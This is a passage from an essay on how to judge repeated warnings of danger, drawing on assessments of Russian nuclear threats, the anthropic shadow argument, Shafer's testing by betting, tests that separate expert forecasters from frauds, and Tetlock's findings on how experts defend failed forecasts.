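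The most serious American estimate concerned Russian defeats on the battlefield, not deliveries. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, reports that in autumn 2022 American intelligence told Biden there was up to a 50% chance of Russian nuclear use if Russian lines failed dramatically and Moscow's control of Crimea was in doubt. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, summarising a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, says the condition was instead that Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson.

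Other accounts omit the condition. The Russian state agency TASS quotes a passage from Woodward in which the White House believed there was a 50% chance, up from 5% and then 10%. A notice for *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026) puts the estimate at "fifty percent or higher". *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) reports that American officials disagreed about what a new intelligence analysis meant.

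A conditional warning is tested only if its condition is met. Russia withdrew from Kherson in November 2022 before Ukraine could surround its troops, and its hold on Crimea never came close to collapse. Suppose an analyst had given encirclement a 20% chance, and nuclear use a 50% chance if encirclement happened. The risk of nuclear use by that route was then 10%. Because the troops escaped, the absence of a nuclear strike was no evidence for or against the 50% estimate. A critic who heard only "50%" would wrongly think that the forecast had been tested and had done badly.

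American action may also have prevented the harm. Sciutto's *US prepared 'rigorously' for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* reports that officials began "preparing rigorously" for a nuclear strike, and Biden told his national security adviser to contact the Russians on all channels. Kühn's *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (2025) reviews the leading theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons and concludes that all of them can explain Russia's restraint to some degree. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether Putin gave way to warnings, respected a taboo or never meant to strike.

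The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich considers only one of them serious, the one in September and October 2022, because most of the others were allusions or gestures with no change in the readiness of nuclear forces. This gives critics of the fear a better argument, since the other 134 were poor reasons for alarm when Russia made them. But for the same reason, their failure to come true is poor evidence that Russia would never carry out a serious threat.

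In nearly all those cases, Western officials said they had seen no preparations for nuclear use. That is reassuring only if they would have noticed any preparations. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, American officials were not certain they would notice Russia moving tactical weapons, which are small enough to transport quietly.

By late 2026 Russia had not used a nuclear weapon. On 23 November Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article claiming that Ukraine and NATO had already crossed the threshold for a nuclear strike (Sanders, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, 2026). He added that Moscow had so far seen no "direct necessity" for one. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, dismissed the article as pressure on the West and said that years of intensive Ukrainian strikes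 on Russian territory had not made nuclear use more likely (OBOZ.UA, *"Сигнал" для Заходу*, 2026).

Days later, a Russian diplomat warned that the world was "inching closer" to nuclear war. Lemon (2026), in *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO*, notes that the American envoy Jared Kushner had just credited Putin with restraint and said Putin had assured negotiators he did not intend to use nuclear weapons.

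Medvedev's article is strong evidence against treating Russia's declared red lines as its real threshold, because by his own account Ukraine and NATO crossed the line and Russia didn't use nuclear weapons. Together with the years of strikes, it supports a much lower estimate of the danger from further weapons of similar kinds, delivered at a similar pace. It is weaker evidence about the danger if Russia's military collapsed. The German security expert Karl-Heinz Kamp says in Ukrinform's *Putin knows that using nuclear weapons would cost him dearly* that nuclear escalation becomes harder to rule out the more cornered Putin feels. Conetta (2023) had given a similar warning in *Tempting Armageddon*, calling the probability of nuclear use modest but rising as Ukrainian forces pushed towards Crimea. Both were worried about Russian losses, which the number of weapons deliveries measures only indirectly.

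### When only survivors can report

Suppose somebody looks up the experimental drug on an internet forum and finds 50 posts from people who took 500 mg and felt fine. The posts would look the same if that dose killed half the people who took it, because those who died couldn't post, so the likelihood ratio is 1. To learn anything about the drug's safety, the reader needs to know how many people took that dose, including those who never wrote about it. Fifty survivors would be strong evidence of safety if only 50 people took it, but not if 100 did and the other 50 died.

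Some researchers think that humanity's own past has this problem. The astronomer Milan Ćirković gives a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that observers would exist today if it had. Observers who look back should then find the catastrophe in their past with probability:

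P(catastrophe given observers) = PQ / (PQ + 1 − P)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is only 9%. Observers who took the frequency in their own history as the true risk would underestimate that risk by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković calls this factor the overconfidence parameter, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), which argues that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented observers from existing, such as very large asteroid impacts.

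The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The main difficulty appears with a revolver that is equally likely to be empty or to have bullets in five of its six chambers. Somebody pulls the trigger once and lives. An onlooker should now put the chance that it was loaded at 1 in 7, because survival was certain if it was empty and had a probability of only 1/6 if it was loaded. The survivor might stay at even odds, arguing that nobody can observe their own death. But they both have the same information about the gun and the trigger, so it is hard to see why they should disagree.

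In the forum case, the reader saw only people who had survived, whereas the onlooker picked out the person with the revolver before the trigger was pulled and could have seen either outcome.

How much this matters for Ćirković's model depends on whether the existence of observers counts as evidence or is taken as given. Suppose P is 50% in a dangerous world and 5% in a safer one, Q is 10% in both, and the geological record shows no catastrophe. If the existence of observers counts as evidence, the probability of a clean record with observers to read it is 50% in the dangerous world and 95% in the safer one, a ratio of 0.53. If their existence is taken as given, the probabilities of a clean record are 91% and 99.5%, a ratio of 0.91. The probability of the dangerous world then falls from 50% to 34% in the first case, but only to 48% in the second.

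Supporters of the anthropic shadow can argue that the universe contains many planets, so observers would exist somewhere whether the danger was high or low, and all of them would find that their own species had survived. Critics can answer that we also know life survived on this planet in particular, which was less likely if the danger was high. The critics' argument seems stronger when the question is how dangerous one particular planet or gun has been. The many-planets argument is more persuasive when the hypotheses differ about which planets have observers at all, and philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases.

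Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoid part of the dispute in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which considers events that would destroy whole planets. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few later planets could form and produce observers before being destroyed. The Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. For asteroids, craters on the Moon offer a simpler check, since they would be there whether or not anyone on Earth had survived.

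This argument doesn't apply to most threshold warnings, because people would survive to observe the harm. A tactical nuclear strike on Ukraine would have left billions of people to report it, and a doctor would notice a patient's death. Even people who warn of human extinction usually expect smaller accidents first, and the absence of those accidents counts as ordinary evidence.

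## Scoring the warner's forecasts

When harm would have been visible, a run of safe outcomes is evidence about the warner as well as the danger. But one safe outcome can't refute a doctor who gave a 2% chance of harm, or even one who gave 99%. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) quotes Popper's admission that probability statements are "in principle impervious to strict falsification".

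But a record can make a set of probabilities very hard to believe. If a doctor says each of three doses has a 90% chance of killing the patient, and the patient survives all three, then either the doctor was wrong or a one-in-a-thousand event happened. Antoine Cournot proposed in 1843 that people should treat very unlikely events as impossible, and by that rule the doctor was wrong. Most records are less extreme, so listeners need a way to measure how badly a warner has done.

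### Testing by betting

In *Testing by betting*, the statistician Shafer (2021) proposes that anyone who doubts a forecaster should bet against them at the forecaster's own odds. The bet can use play money, because its only purpose is to make a point.

A warner who gives harm a probability p should accept 1 − p as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the step is safe. A critic with a stake of 1 can therefore buy 1/(1 − p) tickets. If harm follows, the tickets are worthless. If the step is safe, the critic collects 1/(1 − p) and bets all of it on the next warning. After n safe outcomes at the same probability, the stake has grown to:

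1 / (1 − p)^n

Shafer calls the factor by which the money has grown the betting score. He suggests that a score of 5 might deserve attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level amounts to a bet that pays 20 for 1, so 20 is a useful benchmark between those levels.

| Stated chance of harm | Stake after one safe outcome | Safe outcomes needed to reach 5 | To reach 20 | To reach 100 |
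|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 80 | 149 | 228 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the warner's probabilities are right, the critic's expected gain is zero, whatever the bets. The chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the critic can check the score after every step and stop or continue at will. Shafer imagines betting this way against a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast rain or temperature. Someone who turned $1 into $1,000 over a year or two would have convincing evidence against the forecaster, even though the forecasts had nothing in common.

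*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* is a short story about villagers who misjudge a boy's forecasts. The boy gives a 5% chance of a wolf on three occasions. The villagers find no wolf the first two times, ignore him the third time and get eaten. They had almost no reason to distrust him, because a stake of 1 bet against his forecasts would have grown to only 1.11 after two quiet nights. The story's moral is that many false alarms are not strong evidence against an improbable catastrophe. That holds for two alarms or ten, but not for 59, by which point the stake would have passed 20.

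One reader of the story asked whether the boy meant that a wolf had a 5% chance of coming each night, or whether he cried out whenever he thought the chance was at least 5%. In the second case, his real estimate would sometimes have been much higher, so a critic who bet at 5% would understate how inaccurate his estimates were.

Betting the whole stake on safety suits a critic who thinks harm is impossible, since a single harmful outcome loses everything. Another critic might think only that the warner exaggerates, and put the chance of harm at 2% when the warner says 10%. This critic's best bet multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, after a safe outcome and by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, after a harmful one. Each factor is the likelihood ratio between the critic's view and the warner's. This critic needs 36 safe outcomes to multiply the stake by 20, compared with 29 for the critic who bets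 everything, but can survive a loss. Even a record of 55 safe outcomes and one disaster favors the critic's 2% over the warner's 10% by more than 20 to 1.

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), an earlier version of Shafer's paper, adds that a critic's losing money doesn't show that the forecaster was right. If the first step causes harm, the critic who thought harm impossible is refuted, but this doesn't show that the risk was 10% rather than 3% or 40%.

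### Putin and Penny Panic

Alexander's calculation about Ukraine on Astral Codex Ten belongs in the top row of the table. After three safe deliveries, a stake of 1 bet against the theory that each delivery carries a 2% risk grows to 1/0.98³, or about 1.06. If the theory started with a probability of 50%, it therefore falls only to 48.5%.

Anyone could have worked this out before the first delivery. Shafer recommends calculating in advance the score a critic could hope for if the critic's view were correct, which he calls the implied target. For three deliveries with a forecast risk of 2% each, the target is 1.06. Even a critic who was certain that Putin was bluffing should not have expected three deliveries to settle the argument.

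Penny, who predicts a Republican dictatorship before every election, does much worse because she is more confident. Alexander supposes that Penny gives a 90% chance, that his own estimate is 0.00001%, and that he initially trusts both equally, so his blended estimate is 45%. A safe election has a 10% chance if Penny is right and is nearly certain if Alexander is right, so each one divides the odds that Penny is right by ten.

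| Safe elections | Stake against Penny | Weight on Penny's view | Blended chance of a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.89% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.09% |

The scores against Penny and the worried analyst are 1,000 and 1.06, although each has warned three times without any harm following. Counting false alarms would treat the two records as equal. If Penny had said 2%, her score would also be 1.06. Alexander makes the same point by imagining a listener who believes the 2% forecast and a friend who is carefree. After three safe elections, the odds between the listener and the friend have moved only to about 49 to 51.

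The estimate of 0.09% is still some 9,000 times Alexander's own starting figure, and nearly all of it comes from the small weight he still gives Penny. Her contribution would fall below his 0.00001% only after seven safe elections, because he began by trusting her as much as himself. A listener who had given Penny one chance in a thousand of being right would have started at 0.09%.

### The 95% level

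A warner who thinks danger begins above an unknown threshold gives a different probability of harm for each step. If the warner puts the risk of the next step at r, a safe outcome multiplies the critic's stake by 1/(1 − r). The product of the (1 − r) terms up to level x is the survival probability, which is the warner's probability that every step up to x is safe. A critic who starts with a stake of 1 therefore has 1 divided by that probability after safe outcomes up to x.

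The table shows the stake against the doctor with the log-scale prior from 50 to 5,000 mg.

| Highest safe dose | Survival probability | Stake against the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 85% | 1.2 |
| 250 mg | 65% | 1.5 |
| 500 mg | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 mg | 35% | 2.9 |
| 2,000 mg | 20% | 5.0 |
| 4,000 mg | 4.8% | 20.6 |

The patient who called the doctor a fraud after safely taking 500 mg had only 2 to 1 evidence against the doctor. The ratio would have been the same if the doctor had objected to each of fifty 10 mg increases, because only the highest safe dose counts.

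The stake reaches 20 at 3,972 mg, the dose by which the doctor thinks it 95% likely that harm would have appeared. If the doctor states this 95% level before the first dose, the warning becomes testable, because it has the kind of bound that Popper wanted and the doctor can no longer move that bound each time the patient survives.

The answer also shows whether anyone will ever be able to test the warning. The four priors compared earlier all have a median of 500 mg, but their 95% levels are 950 mg for the uniform prior, 2,161 mg for the exponential, 3,972 mg for the log-scale prior and more than a kilogram for the power law. The power-law doctor may be right, but no patient will ever swallow a kilogram of the drug, so listeners should know from the start that safe doses will never provide 20-to-1 evidence against this doctor.

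A doctor who is only 80% sure that the threshold exists has no 95% level, because the doctor gave even an endless run of safe doses a 20% chance. The stake against this doctor can never exceed 5. At 4,000 mg it stands at 4.2, and the doctor's belief in the danger should have fallen from 80% to 16%. The forecast has held up tolerably well, but the doctor should now expect the drug to be harmless. Such a doctor needs to state in advance both the chance that there is a threshold in the range and the 95% level if there is one.

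### What defeats the score

A critic can't bet against the word "could" because it doesn't state a probability. Tetlock reported readings of it from 0.1 to 0.85, and three safe outcomes turn a stake of 1 into 1.4 at the lowest reading and 296 at the highest. The critic can bet at the lowest plausible reading to get a minimum score, but at 0.1 it takes 29 safe outcomes to reach 20. Since vague warners get the benefit of the doubt for so long, they shouldn't also get credit for a high probability when harm comes.

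Figures supplied after the outcome are no better. Shafer insists that the critic declare the bet before the outcome, in the situation in which the forecaster made the claim. Alexander's calculation doesn't meet this condition, because he supplied the 2% himself, long after the rockets had arrived, as his reading of what warnings about HIMARS amounted to. It shows how little three safe deliveries would prove against an analyst who had said 2%, but it doesn't score anyone who took part in the dispute. If an analyst had privately put the risk at 30% per delivery, the same three deliveries would count against that analyst by 2.9 to 1.

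Critics can also misuse hindsight. Suppose a critic looks back at a warner's record and finds that, on the warner's figures, an outcome at least this bad for the forecasts had only a 5% chance. Calling this 20 to 1 would overstate the evidence against the warner, because the critic never placed that bet and might have chosen a different one at the time. Shafer suggests converting such a probability P to a score of 1/√P − 1, which gives 3.5 for a 5% chance, 9 for 1% and about 31 for 0.1%.

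The epidemiologist Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, replies that this formula has no apparent justification and is "most unnatural". He also wants real examples in which the assumptions behind the probabilities are uncertain. Shafer admits in his earlier version that the choice of formula is arbitrary. Some discount still seems right, unless the critic had clearly been betting on safety all along, as the patient had.

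The discount should be even larger if the critic searched for a bad record. If a hundred warners all give correct probabilities, as many as five of them may at some point be losing by 20 to 1 through bad luck, and a critic can choose to write about those five. Shafer gives an equivalent example in which a scientist tests twenty chemicals and gets one result significant at the 5% level. She has in effect bet $20 and won $20 back, so her score is 1.

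In his slides *Testing by Betting* (2020), Shafer adds that the critic must fix the total amount at risk in advance, because a gambler who bets more when behind can usually appear to be winning. If a disaster wipes out the critic's initial stake of 1, and the critic puts up another 1 and turns it into 20, the score is 20 divided by the 2 risked, or 10.

The most common error is probably to multiply the scores of warnings whose outcomes depend on each other. Suppose a forecaster said in December 1999 that each of ten unprepared countries had a 50% chance of serious computer failures, and none of them had any. If the forecaster thought the outcomes were independent, the score is 2^10, or 1,024. But the forecaster may have thought that the Y2K bug would be serious either everywhere or nowhere. In that case, the forecaster gave a 50% chance that all ten countries would be safe, and the score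 is 2.

Suppose ten analysts each give a 10% chance of escalation after one delivery of weapons, and the delivery passes safely. A stake of 1 bet against each analyst, at that analyst's own odds, grows to 1.11. Multiplying the ten results together gives 2.9, but this overstates the evidence against the analysts because they all forecast the same delivery.

The same problem is less obvious with successive steps. Before the first dose, the doctor could truthfully have given a 15% chance that 100 mg would be lethal, 35% for 250 mg and 50% for 500 mg. A critic who treats these as separate bets gets a score of 3.6 after 500 mg. The correct score is 2, because a threshold below 100 mg is also below 250 and 500 mg, and the critic has counted it three times. In Shafer's method, each bet has to use the warner's probability given everything that has happened so far, which for the doctor means the next-step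 risks.

### Experts who know nothing

A good score shows that the stated probabilities fitted the outcomes, but it may not show that the forecaster knew anything. Many forecasting competitions check calibration, for example whether harm followed about 20% of the warnings that gave it a 20% chance. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a method that passes this test in the long run on any sequence of events, using no knowledge of what causes them (Pomatto, *Testable Forecasts*, 2019).

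*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for safety), so lower is better. Suppose two of a hundred steps cause harm. One warner gives 2% every time. Another gives 20% to ten steps, including both harmful ones, and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second distinguished riskier steps from safer ones. The first warner's Brier score is 0.0196, and the second's is 0.0160.

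Critics of a warner, including critics of the case for AI catastrophe, often ask for a claim that evidence could refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) show in *Falsifiability* that an expert who knows nothing can make such a claim with almost no risk of being refuted.

Suppose an urn holds balls of 100 possible colours. A tester will draw one ball and wants to hire somebody who knows what is in the urn. To keep out frauds, the tester requires every applicant to name at least one colour as impossible, pays 1 for the claim, and imposes a fine of 50 if that colour is drawn. A fraud who always names red might lose, since the urn could be full of red balls. But a fraud who picks a colour at random has a 1% chance of being fined, whatever is in the urn. The expected fine is therefore 0.5, which leaves the fraud an expected gain of 0.5 from applying.

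The general result covers theories about an endless series of events. Suppose each event is either harmful or safe. The fraud divides the series into blocks of 10, 11, 12 events and so on, and declares one randomly chosen sequence impossible in each block. This theory is always falsifiable, because after any amount of data some future sequence would still refute it. But the chance that any forbidden sequence ever occurs is less than 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 and so on, or about 0.2%. The fraud can make this chance as small as he likes by starting with longer blocks.

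Olszewski and Sandroni chose their assumptions to make the fraud's task hard. The tester has unlimited data and never stops testing, the fine can be as large as the tester likes, and the fraud expects the worst possible events. The tester has no prior beliefs about which theories are plausible, and can't see that the fraud chose at random. The last two assumptions matter most for warnings. A real listener would laugh at a doctor who announced that the lethal dose could be anything except 3,141 mg. That claim is falsifiable and safe from refutation but useless for judging the next dose, so listeners should ask for more than falsifiability.

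Paying experts when the data agree with them doesn't work either. Under conditions that Olszewski and Sandroni set out, a fraud will accept any such contract that a real expert would accept. But they also found a contract that only real experts accept, and it resembles asking for a 95% level. In their example, based on Popper's swans, the tester uses the expert's theory to find a number m such that the theory gives at most a 5% chance of seeing white swans for at least m periods and then one of another colour. The expert receives 0.1 at the start and loses 1 if this happens.

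A real expert gains at least 0.05 on average. A fraud has to choose a theory without knowing when the first non-white swan will come, and it could always come later than almost any m the fraud might have chosen. In that worst case the fraud loses at least 0.8 on average, so a fraud who judges by the worst case will refuse. Less pessimistic frauds might accept, and even the pessimistic ones fail only if the data take this course.

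Several related results also support making experts commit themselves early. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) shows that any test frauds can't pass must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. A tester who asks only for the probability of the next event can't run such a test. The doctor would have to make this kind of prediction to answer the earlier question about how dangerous 1,000 mg would be if 500 mg proved safe.

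*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which experts must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a precise prediction about future frequencies. Real experts pass and frauds can't manipulate the test, provided the theories can be learned from data. *Claim Validation* (2014) shows that experts can evade rejection if they may stay sceptical of a general claim however much evidence supports it, like a doctor who never has to concede that a drug is safe. If they have to accept well-supported claims as probably true, a tester can catch them.

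The 95% level makes it possible to test the doctor's claim about this drug, but not whether the doctor knows anything about drugs. Pomatto proves that a test can separate experts from frauds only if the tester restricts which forecasts are permitted, and only if some mixture of the permitted forecasts is very different from every one of them. The second condition fails for a single drug if the doctor may announce any distribution of thresholds between 50 and 5,000 mg, because a mixture of two such distributions is another one. A doctor who knows nothing can always name a 95% level near 5,000 mg with little risk of being proved wrong. To find out whether the doctor knows anything, the tester needs forecasts for other drugs or from another doctor.

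### Comparison with a rival

An expert who can fool a test alone will find it much harder when compared with someone who knows the truth. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes how the test works. The tester starts with equal trust in both experts, multiplies the probabilities each gave to what happened, and picks the expert with the higher product. This is the same calculation as betting on one expert's forecasts at the other's odds.

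Suppose the doctor with the uniform prior and the doctor with the power-law prior both advise the patient. Both gave a 50% chance that 500 mg would be safe, so the first three doses don't favour either doctor. If the patient then dies at 1,000 mg, the uniform prior had given that outcome a 50% chance at the outset and the power-law prior 9%, which favours the uniform prior by 5.3 to 1. If the patient lives, the uniform prior is ruled out, because it gave that outcome no chance.

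Feinberg and Stewart propose a test called cross-calibration, which compares two experts' forecasts. The tester takes, for example, every occasion when one expert said 40% and the other said 30%, and checks how often the event happened. It can't have happened both 40% and 30% of the time, so if the experts keep disagreeing, at least one must fail. A real expert always passes in the long run. A fraud tested beside a real expert fails for all but a topologically small set of possible truths.

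Both results assume that one of the experts is informed, and a tester usually can't know this. *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) shows that if none of the experts knows anything, they can each independently invent forecasts that will probably pass, however events turn out. This holds for any test that is unlikely to reject the true probabilities. Feinberg and Stewart avoid this problem with a stricter version of their test, which two frauds can hardly ever both pass. But this version rejects some real experts, and it works only if the frauds don't coordinate their random choices. Warners who read and repeat each other's estimates may well break that condition.

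A listener who has no informed rival to compare with the warner can use their own beliefs instead. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes a test of whether an expert predicted the data better than the tester's own prior did. Under general conditions, the test probably separates real experts from frauds, where that probability is calculated from the tester's prior. It rejects real experts when the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities anyway.

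The margin by which an expert must beat the benchmark also matters. In one of Pomatto's examples, the tester passes anyone who does better than a fixed benchmark forecast by any amount. A fraud can pick one possible history at random, call it impossible, and raise the probability of every other history slightly above the benchmark. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible histories, so the fraud passes 99.9% of the time. Requiring the expert to beat the benchmark by 20 to 1 would prevent this, since a fraud has at most a 5% chance of doing so if the benchmark is right. But it would also fail a real expert whose forecasts were only slightly better than the benchmark. That is a serious drawback when the warnings are of 2% risks and people disagree over whether the true figure is 1% or 3%.

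## Telling a justified postponement from an evasion

Critics can score a warner's forecast only if the warner doesn't change it. After a safe step, most warners say the danger lies further up, which sounds like an excuse to a critic who predicted the step would be safe. Sometimes it is one, but the postponement is justified if the warner's original beliefs already implied it, as they often did. For example, the same life table that gives an average man of 80 a life expectancy of about 88 also implies that, if he reaches 88, he can expect to live into his early nineties.

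### Truncating and shifting

After a safe step, a consistent warner only rules out the levels already passed, so the remaining levels keep their relative probabilities. Before the first dose, the doctor with the log-scale prior thought a threshold between 1,000 and 2,000 mg was as likely as one between 2,000 and 4,000 mg. After 500 mg proves safe, the two ranges should still be equally likely. If the doctor now calls the higher range three times as likely, he or she has shifted the prior upward in a way the safe dose can't justify.

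Some honest warners keep placing the danger the same distance ahead, so that pattern alone doesn't prove evasion. A doctor with the exponential prior always puts the median threshold 500 mg above the highest safe dose, by truncation alone, and could have said so before the first dose. But a critic's stake against this doctor doubles with every further 500 mg taken safely.

Suppose the doctor with the log-scale prior, whose range ends at 5,000 mg, sees the patient survive 4,000 mg. Truncating the prior leaves only thresholds between 4,000 and 5,000 mg, but the doctor instead announces that the range runs up to 50,000 mg.

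| | Original range, 50 to 5,000 mg | Extended range, 50 to 50,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, before the first dose, of surviving 4,000 mg | 4.8% | 37% |
| Stake against the doctor after 4,000 mg | 20.6 | 2.7 |
| Median threshold now | 4,472 mg | 14,142 mg |
| Risk of going from 4,000 to 5,000 mg | 100% | 9% |

The extension makes the next dose look far safer. Listeners should still judge the doses the patient has already taken by the original range, because the critic was betting against that range. Applying the new range to those doses would wrongly improve the doctor's record. The score of 20.6 therefore doesn't change, and the new range gets a separate score, though listeners now have reason to trust the doctor less.

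The new, wider range may still be closer to the truth. The limit of 5,000 mg was a guess, and survival up to 4,000 mg is about 7.5 times as likely under the wider range. A doctor who had initially given the wider range a 10% chance of being correct would now give it 46%, without shifting the range. But this more careful doctor gave only an 8% chance of survival up to 4,000 mg, so the stake against the forecast is still 12.5.

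A separate reason could justify a larger move. Suppose a blood test shows that the patient clears the drug ten times faster than expected, so every possible threshold should be ten times higher and the range becomes 500 to 50,000 mg. The test would have justified this change before the first dose too, and a different result could have moved the range down. If a doctor finds reasons to revise only after safe doses, and always upward, listeners should suspect that the doctor is looking for a way to preserve the warning.

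The same test works for dates. Suppose a warner gives a 50% chance of harm within the next two years, and repeats that forecast after every two quiet years. Five of these windows pass safely. Under the warner's forecasts, the chance of that was 1 in 32, or about 3%. A stake of 1 bet against the warner at those odds, with the winnings rebet each time, would have grown to 32. The warner may have been consistent, because a constant risk stays the same after each quiet window, but can still be badly wrong. Suppose a listener initially placed equal trust in this warner and in a rival who put the risk at 5% per window. The listener should now put the risk in the sixth window at about 7%.

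To check for consistency, the listener needs a forecast for the whole period as well as for the next window. If the risk was 50% in each of the five windows, given that the earlier ones were safe, the warner should have started with a 97% chance of harm within the ten years. Suppose the warner actually gave 50% for the first window and 60% for all five together. That left 10% for the other four windows, or 2.5% each if spread evenly. After a safe first window, the risk in the second should have been 5% (2.5% out of the remaining 50%), so a warner who said 50% again had moved the predicted danger to a later window.

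### How experts defend failed forecasts

Tetlock collected both experts' forecasts and their excuses. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* draws on 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says the experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, and the project ran for almost 20 years. The experts usually rated the chances of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position.

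Experts were often very sure of themselves, but those who said they were at least 80% certain were right 45% of the time, according to Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*. The forecasters who should have been most surprised by events stayed nearly as confident in their theories as the others.

Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, required them to. He divided them into hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs moved 19% of the required amount when their forecasts failed and 80% when they succeeded. Foxes moved 59% and 60%, respectively.

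Take the doctor who was 80% sure of the danger and should be 67% sure after three safe doses. A doctor who updated like a fox would be 72% sure, and one who updated like a hedgehog would still be about 77% sure. Over many forecasts, the hedgehogs' asymmetry matters more than their slowness. Suppose success and failure are equally likely each time and each should move belief by ten points, so the changes should average to zero. Foxes would gain six points or lose almost six, which roughly cancels out. Hedgehogs would gain eight or lose two, becoming about three points more confident per forecast on average.

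LeCompte lists seven defences that experts used. One was "off on timing", the claim that the event would still happen, only later. Another was the close-call defence, the claim that the event had almost happened, so the expert was almost right. Collins reports that experts commonly used the close-call defence for themselves, but almost nobody used it to excuse a rival's failed forecast. According to Bet On It, experts whose forecasts came true rarely conceded that they had almost been wrong.

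Tetlock's 1998 paper on close calls, subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", found the same double standard among professional observers of world politics. They accepted claims that events had nearly gone another way if this protected a failed forecast, but rejected them if they threatened a favourite explanation of the past. Both tendencies were stronger in people who liked simple, settled explanations. Tetlock's later chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* found that experts with this preference were also more overconfident and clung to their beliefs more.

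Hedgehogs used these defences more than foxes did and had more failures to explain. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap with the foxes. Collins suggests, as a partial excuse, that the experts were filling in a survey with no serious stakes and probably answered many questions without much thought. That might explain careless forecasts, but not why the experts excused only their own near misses.

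"Off on timing" is a legitimate defence if the forecaster had already assigned some of the probability to later dates. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that a government will fall in the first decade, 30% in the second and 20% later or never. If the government survives the first decade, the chance that it falls in the second rises to 60%, and the postponement is justified. If the expert had given 90% to the first decade and 5% to the second, the chance for the second would now be 50%. The expert could still truthfully say that the government may well fall later, but a critic who had bet 1 unit against a fall in the first decade, at the expert's odds, would now have 10.

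Some hedgehogs complained that Tetlock's questions covered too short a period for their long-term trends to show. Collins answers that these hedgehogs disagreed about where the world was heading, so at most a few of them could be right in the end. Researchers can also score long forecasts by waiting. *Long range subjective probability* returns to questions about national borders and nuclear powers that Tetlock's experts answered in 1988 and 1997 and that nobody could fully settle until 2022.

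A warner can legitimately claim to have been "almost right" if the close call was more likely on the warner's view than on the critic's, as when the first of two barriers fails. The warner must also apply the same rule to warnings that came true. Suppose a warner gives a 50% chance of harm on ten occasions, and harm follows on three. The warner counts four close calls among the safe outcomes as half a harm each, which raises the total to five, as forecast. But if two of the three harms only just happened, the same rule counts each of those as half a harm too, and the total falls to four.

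Some Soviet specialists who had expected the USSR to last said the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved communism. The coup collapsed within days, so it seems weak evidence that the Soviet Union nearly survived.

The other five defences can also be fair.

| Defence | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|
| The test of the forecast was flawed | The warner had stated a condition in advance, and it was never met |
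| An unlikely outside event intervened | Evidence shows that the event, or somebody's precautions, prevented the harm |
| The future is unpredictable | The warner had not claimed to be confident |
| It was the right mistake to make | The warner is defending the precaution and not the stated probability |
| It was bad luck | The warner's stated probability made such an outcome reasonably likely |

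"The right mistake" needs particular care with warnings about disasters. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the burden of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking at any risk above 1%, provided that it works. Someone who believes the risk is 5% therefore does not need to say 50%, and will lose credibility needed for the next step by doing so.

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed can always say that their timing was off or that the event almost happened. People who give vague warnings hardly need these excuses, because they can't be wrong about timing if they never gave a date.

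### Popper and Lakatos on rescuing a theory

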